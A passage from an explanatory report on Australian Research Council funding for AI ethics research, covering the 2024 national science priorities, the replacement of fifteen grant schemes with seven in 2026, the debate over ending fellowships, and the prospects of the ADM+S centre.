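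According to the same evaluation, reported by InnovationAus, the grants added A$184.3 billion to Australia's GDP, with effects lasting until 2046. Dividing that by the grants' value, A$17.6 billion in 2022 dollars, gives a return of more than ten to one. The ARC uses the lower figure of A$3.32, which must rest on a different calculation.

GDP is also a poor measure of the benefits of much of this work. If a study leads a welfare agency to withdraw software that wrongly cuts people's payments, those people are better off, but little of that benefit may appear in GDP.

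## How does this research fit national priorities, and what will the new grant schemes change?

The Australian Government publishes a list of priorities for the research it funds. According to Startup Daily's *Labor’s updated science priorities add AI, quantum and robotics*, the list issued in August 2024 was the first with a particular focus on AI. The previous list, which Tony Abbott's government issued in 2015, had nine priorities: food, soil and water, transport, cybersecurity, energy, resources, advanced manufacturing, environmental change and health. Most of these are industries or natural resources, and none is about law or democracy. ADM+S won its grant in 2019, under the old list, so a subject evidently does not need its own priority to attract one of the ARC's largest grants.

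The 2024 list has five broad goals: a net zero future, healthy communities, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander knowledge systems, the environment, and "a secure and resilient nation". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s National Science and Research Priorities* (2024) names AI under two of them:

- **Net zero:** "advancing critical technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), quantum and robotics" to cut emissions in environmentally responsible ways.
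- **A secure and resilient nation:** "technology design frameworks (including for artificial intelligence)" that make democracy more resilient and limit threats to the economy, national security and social cohesion.

Most ARC-funded work on AI ethics fits the priority that mentions democracy far better than the one on net zero emissions. Seth Lazar studies what would make power exercised through AI legitimate, and ADM+S's study of search results is relevant to polarisation, which the same priority mentions. The new centre on work could come under the net zero priority, which includes helping workers adapt and keep learning. Victoria Lorrimar won a Future Fellowship to study people who ask AI for spiritual guidance, a project that is hard to place under any of the priorities.

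In March 2026, the education minister, Jason Clare, gave the ARC a shorter version of the list. His *Statement of Expectations March 2026* (Clare, 2026) mentions AI only among the technologies for a net zero future, next to clean energy and advanced materials. Its line on a secure and resilient nation refers to democratic institutions but not to AI. This may mean little, because Clare was reducing several pages to five bullet points, and the full list still applies. Elsewhere in the letter, he encouraged research that supports democracy and the rule of law, which could easily include work on automated government decisions.

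### How much do the priorities affect a decision?

National priorities have only a modest effect in most schemes. Applicants state whether their proposal relates to a priority, and assessors consider its potential contribution "where relevant", according to the Australian Research Council's (ARC) *National Science and Research Priorities*. The ARC also funds research unrelated to any priority. In Discovery Projects, contribution to a priority is only part of the score for benefit, so a good fit can help a strong proposal but isn't enough to get a weak one funded. The ARC plans to reconsider the national interest statement applicants must write.

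The priorities matter more when they are part of a scheme's purpose, because a proposal must serve that purpose to win funding. They also matter more when the minister makes the final decision, as with the Centres of Excellence.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) says that about 80% of the research it funds supports national priorities, but it doesn't explain how it reached this figure. It probably comes from what applicants declare. If so, it shows that most successful applicants can connect their work to a priority, which isn't difficult when the list covers health, the environment and social cohesion. The ARC's *$99.8 million investment backs research partnerships aligned with Australia's national priorities* presents 178 Linkage Projects as aligned with these priorities, including research on herbicide-resistant weeds, cooperative housing, and AI that helps people with intellectual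 disabilities to work.

The 80% figure can't show that the priorities influenced who won grants. If 80% of unsuccessful applicants also claimed a link, the priorities may have made no difference. The figure also doesn't measure how much research concerns AI, or how much of that is about governing AI rather than building it.

### Fifteen schemes become seven

On 22 July 2026, the ARC published its plan to replace all fifteen of its schemes. Centres of Excellence will end, as will fellowships that pay the salaries of mid-career and senior researchers. Peter Shergold, who chairs the ARC Board, told Clare in the ARC's *Statement of Intent August 2026* (2026) that every scheme in the new program would align more closely with government priorities, particularly one called Prioritise.

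The Australian Research Council (ARC) says it is changing the program because it had grown from six schemes in 2002 to fifteen, with a lot of paperwork, and because fellowships had taken a growing share of the money. In 2023, about 45% of funded investigators were senior researchers and only 15% were within five years of their PhD. The ARC also cites research that found diminishing returns from concentrating money on a few people, and it estimates from its own modelling that the new program could support up to 200 more projects a year.

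The table matches the six schemes that have funded most AI ethics research with their nearest successors. The matches are judgements based on purpose and size, and the amounts and shares are indicative. Opening dates come from the Australian Research Council's *New NCGP Schemes*.

| Current scheme | Nearest successor | ARC money per grant | Longest term | Share of yearly funds | Grants per round | Opens |
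|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of Excellence | Prioritise | A$4–6 million a year | 7 years | About 7%, every second year | About 3 | Late 2028 for expressions of interest; April–June 2029 for full applications |
| Discovery Projects | Breakthrough | A$200,000–600,000 a year | 5 years | About 50% or 62%, in alternate years | About 700 | July–September 2028 |
| Discovery Projects (small or high-risk) | Explore | A$50,000–400,000 a year | 3 years | About 5% | About 150 | March 2027 |
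| Linkage Projects | Collaborate | A$1–2 million a year | 5 years | About 19%, every second year | About 60 | January–March 2028 |
| Australian Laureate Fellowships | Lead and Mentor | Up to A$250,000 a year, plus two postdoctoral researchers and two research students | 5 years | About 5% | About 50 | July–September 2027 |
| Future Fellowships | No direct successor; Lead and Mentor or Breakthrough, without the fellow's salary | As above | 5 years | As above | As above | As above |
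| DECRA | Initiate Fellowships | Salary plus about A$50,000 a year | 3 years | About 16% | About 300 | April–June 2027 |

The seventh scheme, Indigenous Excellence, is for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers up to fifteen years past their PhD. It will receive about 5% of the funds, compared with 1% for the scheme it replaces.

The ARC's review also gives a lower share for Breakthrough, 40%, which doesn't match its own modelling. The modelling gives the scheme A$516 million or A$636 million, depending on the year, out of a little over A$1 billion.

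The move to the new schemes will take several years. According to *Revitalised NCGP*, from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the new schemes will open one at a time, and the ARC will announce opportunities under the old ones during the transition. People who already hold grants will keep them. Assessment will change too, and the ARC is considering AI as a supplement to peer review. It says it would first examine accuracy, bias and data security, which are also concerns in the research it funds on other agencies' software.

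### The argument over fellowships

Most research bodies welcomed the redesign. DASSH (2026), which represents university deans of arts, social sciences and humanities, approved of the simpler structure and the support for early-career and Indigenous researchers. It asked that the reforms continue to recognise and support its disciplines, partly because those disciplines help ensure that new technology benefits communities. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia also supported the overall direction.

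The main objection was to the loss of salaries for established researchers. ATSE (2026), the academy for technology and engineering, supported the reforms but cited a survey of nearly 3,500 researchers in warning that insecure employment lasts well into mid-career. Times Higher Education's *More grants for ECRs in Australian Research Council overhaul* (2026) reported that lobbyists also expected the new opportunities for novices to disadvantage established researchers.

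The ARC accepts that universities will have to change how they plan their staffing. It says mid-career researchers can still lead projects under most of the new schemes, and that universities should rely less on short-term jobs that depend on its grants. This is a reasonable account of how universities ought to behave, but the ARC can't make them create permanent posts. The Australian Institute of Physics' *Call for member contributions* (2026) adds that the change could even hurt junior researchers, who often get their start by filling in for a senior colleague on a fellowship.

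Humanities researchers have particular reason to worry because the ARC is the only source of government funding for basic humanities research, as the Australian Academy of the Humanities noted in *Review of the Australian Research Council, National Competitive Grants Program* (2024). A philosopher who loses the chance of an ARC fellowship therefore has few other places to apply. The academy had welcomed the ARC's earlier proposal for "bold reform" (*The ARC proposes bold plan for national grants*), but it was upset about the fellowships, according to Future Campus' *ARC Grant Reforms Finally Unveiled*.

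The final plan improved on an earlier draft for early-career researchers. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia (2025) had warned that fellowships of less than two years, open only to people already at a university, could make it hard to keep or attract talent. Initiate Fellowships can last three years, and the ARC will reserve some of the money for people within two years of their PhD.

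Several bodies thought the larger problem was the total budget. Future Campus reported that the Australian Academy of Science called the plan a sensible "response to scarcity". The Group of Eight's *ARC review underscores the need for increased R&D investment* makes a similar point in its title. The Australian Institute of Physics calculates that funding from the ARC and the National Health and Medical Research Council has fallen by 19% in real terms over twelve years.

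### What could small AI ethics teams gain or lose?

These responses were mostly about careers, infrastructure and money, so the schemes' likely effects on AI ethics research are inferred from their published terms.

More project grants should help researchers who already have secure jobs. Breakthrough would fund about 700 projects a round, compared with 538 Discovery Projects in 2026. The social sciences depend heavily on this kind of funding. In 2021, more than 80% of their ARC money came through the Discovery scheme, according to the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. Project budgets will also be able to cover the salaries of early-career researchers named as chief investigators. A law professor could then bring in a recent graduate as a salaried chief investigator. Under the current rules, the graduate can be paid only as an assistant.

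The extra grants may not improve applicants' odds, however. People who would once have applied for a Future Fellowship may apply to Breakthrough, and the ARC's modelling doesn't account for such changes in behaviour.

Small projects could also fall below Breakthrough's minimum of A$200,000 a year. Monash's study of sexualised deepfakes received about A$100,000 a year. The sixteen AI-related projects from the 2024 Discovery round average less than A$175,000 a year if they run for three years, as most ARC grants do. Teams like these could design larger projects, which they might welcome if their budgets have been too small. Otherwise they would have to try Explore, which has far fewer grants and is meant for risky, potentially "transformative" ideas. Assessors may not consider careful interviews with victims of deepfake abuse transformative, though they are valuable research.

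The gap is wider for research with outside partners. The project on AI and insurance received A$495,000 from the ARC in total, while Collaborate starts at A$1 million a year. A similar project would probably have to apply to Breakthrough or Explore, both of which allow partners. That could help, because the ARC plans to ask partners for only low or minimal contributions in its smaller schemes. A consumer group with little money could then be the main partner in a study of insurers' software, and no insurer would need to help fund it.

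The end of Future Fellowships is the clearest loss. Lazar and Lorrimar each won one, as did two members of ADM+S in 2025. The fellowships gave them several years to spend mainly on research. Project grants will still pay for some relief from teaching, but that doesn't help researchers without a continuing job, because they aren't employed to teach.

### Could ADM+S have a successor?

ADM+S would be about the right size for Prioritise. Its average of A$4.5 million a year from the ARC falls within the new scheme's range, and a Prioritise grant can also last seven years. But the centre's grant term ends in August 2027, almost two years before full applications to Prioritise are due. Allowing for assessment time, a successor would be unlikely to start before 2030.

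In its 2026 plan, ADM+S mentions neither an extension nor a successor. It prioritises "legacy planning" so that people keep using its research after the ARC grant ends. UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society* also describes the centre as funded until 2027. ADM+S had A$9.9 million left at the end of 2025, enough for about fifteen months at that year's rate of spending, but it may need much of that before August 2027. The centre would presumably need the ARC's agreement to use the rest to stay open longer.

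The Australian Internet Observatory, which maintains the centre's tools for collecting data from online platforms, has separate government funding, and ADM+S's *2024 annual report released* describes it as a likely "lasting legacy" of the centre. Groups of members could also apply to Collaborate from early 2028, or to Discovery Projects while that scheme remains open. None of this would preserve the centre as a whole. In 2025 it had 108 PhD students and 34 postdoctoral researchers, and any postdoctoral researchers more than five years past their PhD will be too senior for an Initiate Fellowship.

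Applicants for Prioritise grants would also face strong competition. The ARC expects to award about three grants per round across all fields, compared with the eight Centres of Excellence it announced in the latest round. The ARC has modelled funding of about A$71 million for Prioritise in each year the scheme runs. If that has to cover the grants' full terms, as the figures for the other schemes suggest, three equal grants would receive less than A$24 million each. By comparison, ADM+S received A$31.8 million at 2019 prices.

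A minister could ask for a centre on AI governance before 2029, because Prioritise allows extra rounds at the government's direction, paid for from the next regular round. Nothing in Clare's letter suggests that he plans to do so.

### Would a priority scheme favour AI governance?

The 2024 national priorities could well support research on AI ethics and automated decision-making. They explicitly include frameworks for designing AI that protect democracy, and a team of lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists could apply under that heading without presenting its work as mainly one discipline. The Australian Research Council's *Strategy 2026–2035* also commits the council to funding the humanities and social sciences as well as the sciences. A government worried about deepfakes in elections or errors in automated welfare could therefore readily fund research on them.

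The scheme's stated purpose better suits research that builds technology. Prioritise is meant to improve Australia's "global competitiveness and/or sovereign capabilities", and the ARC may take its topics from the priorities of the National Reconstruction Fund, which invests government money in industry. A team developing Australian AI models would easily fit that description, but a team studying whether courts should use such models would have to argue that good governance is also a national capability. The wording of the national priorities could also change before anyone wins a grant, because the government reviews them every five years and the next review is due around 2029.

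The minister will approve Prioritise grants, and apparently Collaborate grants as well, since the ARC will classify both as designated programs. The Board currently approves Linkage Projects, so some research with partners would move back under political control. This could discourage proposals to investigate the government's own software, particularly after Simon Birmingham refused eleven humanities grants. However, ADM+S also needed a minister's approval, which the same government gave about a year after those refusals became public.

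Because there are so few Prioritise grants, AI governance research may be most likely to win one as part of a larger bid to build AI systems. Lawyers and ethicists on such a team could improve the systems' design, but they would be in a weak position to argue that an agency shouldn't use the systems at all.
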